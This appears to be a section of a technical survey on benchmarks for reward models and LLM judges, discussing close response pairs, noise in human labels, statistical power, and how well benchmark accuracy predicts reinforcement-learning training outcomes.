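SESSE's ties are one example of close pairs, because a judge whose votes split evenly probably detects little difference between the responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 25 points lower on these ties, which suggests that close pairs are much harder, but the drop was measured on only about 35 pairs. Lee and colleagues also examined the cases where SESSE did worse than the ordinary verdict. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they attribute 48% of these cases to practically equivalent responses. If they are right, *RewardBench* contains some pairs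 that careful raters would have called ties.

In RewardBench 2's factuality domain, some rejected responses contain errors that a language model made on its own, while others contain subtle errors that Malik and colleagues instructed models to add. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural errors. An evaluator's score therefore depends on how the wrong responses were produced, and deliberate errors may make a benchmark easier than real use.

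Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) selected close cases for *DeepResearch RewardBench*, a benchmark of long research reports written by AI agents. They dropped groups of reports whose quality scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100, or more than 30 points for one of the two sources. They also required the reports in each group to be of similar length, so that an evaluator could not succeed by preferring the longer one.

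Close pairs need reliable labels. The labels here first came from two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which applied detailed scoring guides. Liu and colleagues kept a group only if most of the separate quality scores or a second model supported its order. Human experts then removed cases where they completely disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average of the 19 evaluators tested, but it may share some preferences with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied some of the labels.

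One part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) directly uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses and either pick a winner or declare a tie. The other part uses responses to questions with known answers. If a researcher calculates accuracy only from Arena votes with a winner, a reward model's score doesn't fall when it strongly prefers one of two responses that people judged equal.

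Human votes may also limit how far apart evaluators can score. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their reward models, three of them deliberately poor, on several benchmarks. The other 14 scored from 49.8% to 72.6% on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5% to 63.5% on PPE's human votes. Noisy labels and close pairs would narrow the range, but they cannot be the only reason, because the range was also narrow on PPE's questions with known answers, from 57.5% to 64.6%.

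Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of the noise in human labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% for Anthropic-HH, an early set of human preferences. If annotators make errors independently, about 25% of the labels are wrong, and a perfect evaluator would agree with only about 75% of them. Wang and colleagues argue instead that people disagree for legitimate reasons, which would mean that some pairs have no correct order. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores rather than a single number.

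### Gaps that these benchmarks can detect

The sample-size formula from the previous section gives the smallest gap each benchmark can detect with 80% power. Here $d$ is the share of items on which exactly one evaluator is right.

| Benchmark | Items | $d=0.1$ | $d=0.2$ | $d=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, all prompts weighted equally | 1,865 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
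| RewardBench 2, average of six domains | 1,865 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points | 9.5 points |
| DeepResearch RewardBench, pairs only | 160 | 7.0 points | 9.9 points | 14.0 points |

Averaging by domain makes the RewardBench 2 score less precise, because small domains such as Ties count as much as large ones. If $d$ is the same in every domain, the average is only as precise as a plain accuracy over about 1,290 prompts. The leader is 2.0 points ahead of second place, which is less than any value in that row.

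Using part of the data for development reduces precision further. Yue and colleagues set aside 100 prompts from each domain to write instructions for their judges, which leaves only 60 of the 160 prompts in the precise instructions domain for testing. With $d = 0.2$, their average over five domains can detect a gap of about 4.8 points. The improvements of 12 to 19 points over an uninstructed judge are well above this threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead of 1.9 points over a simpler version of the same method is below it, although Yue and colleagues average three runs, which removes some of the noise.

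JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to difficult questions with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues list scores of 58.4%, 59.4% and 63.8% for three older reward models on it. Evaluators this inaccurate probably disagree often, so $d$ is likely to be large, and 350 pairs are too few to rank these three reliably.

On the 160 pairs of DeepResearch RewardBench, GPT-4.1 scored 91.9% and Kimi K2 87.5%, a difference of seven pairs. GPT-4.1 ranked first of the 19 evaluators on these pairs but only eleventh at picking the best of three reports, where it scored 60.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.3%. This 31-point gap is far too large to be chance with 138 groups of three. Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the best report scores higher than all the others, so ties could have contributed to the gap if GPT-4.1 rated each report separately, but the published accuracies do not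 show how often it tied.

The benchmark also has 33 groups of four, so each group is worth about 3 percentage points. Results on so few groups can reveal a very weak evaluator but cannot rank the good ones.

### Whether accuracy predicts training results

Developers want a benchmark that predicts how useful a reward model will be. In 2024, Wen and colleagues examined whether accuracy on such benchmarks is related to later performance. According to Malik and colleagues, Razin and colleagues found in 2025 that the variance of the scores a reward model gives a language model's outputs also matters in training.

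Accuracy does not measure this variance because it depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores three responses 3, 0 and −3 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 0.03, 0 and −0.03. Training usually penalises a language model for moving away from its starting point, and the smaller rewards may be too weak to outweigh that penalty. Methods such as GRPO remove the difference in scale, but they learn nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards. Such ties are useful if the responses are equally good, but otherwise they discard information about which responses are better.

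In the first of two tests of the connection, Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Scores in the Ties domain were less closely related to these results, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of a test that requires the same skill.

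They then used 17 of the reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Picking the best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu 3 models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
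| 5 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or trained on different prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The nine matching reward models differed by up to 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the results after PPO were almost the same. Their benchmark scores and post-PPO scores have a correlation of about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the average only from 54.1 to 54.5. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 8B SFT but had different later training. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RewardBench, PPE and another benchmark. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary for training but not sufficient.

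The choice of statistic may also matter. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, trained language models with different reward models and had people compare the results. According to its *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, accuracy and ROC AUC on questions with known answers predicted the human rankings better than the other measures. ROC AUC is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one, with half credit for ties. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank single responses, such as training, while Spearman's rank correlation may suit the ranking of whole models. This matches the distinction between segment-level and system-level evaluation in translation.

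None of these results separates close pairs from other pairs. Ranking a close pair in the wrong order does little harm by itself, because the response that wins is almost as good. But a language model in training produces many responses of similar quality, especially as it improves, so most comparisons may eventually be between close pairs.

The high correlation for picking the best of 16 is weak evidence about that situation. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that choosing among their responses revealed less about the reward model. A more direct test would be to train the same language model twice, each time with a different reward model, where the two reward models are equally accurate on easy pairs but differ in accuracy on close ones.
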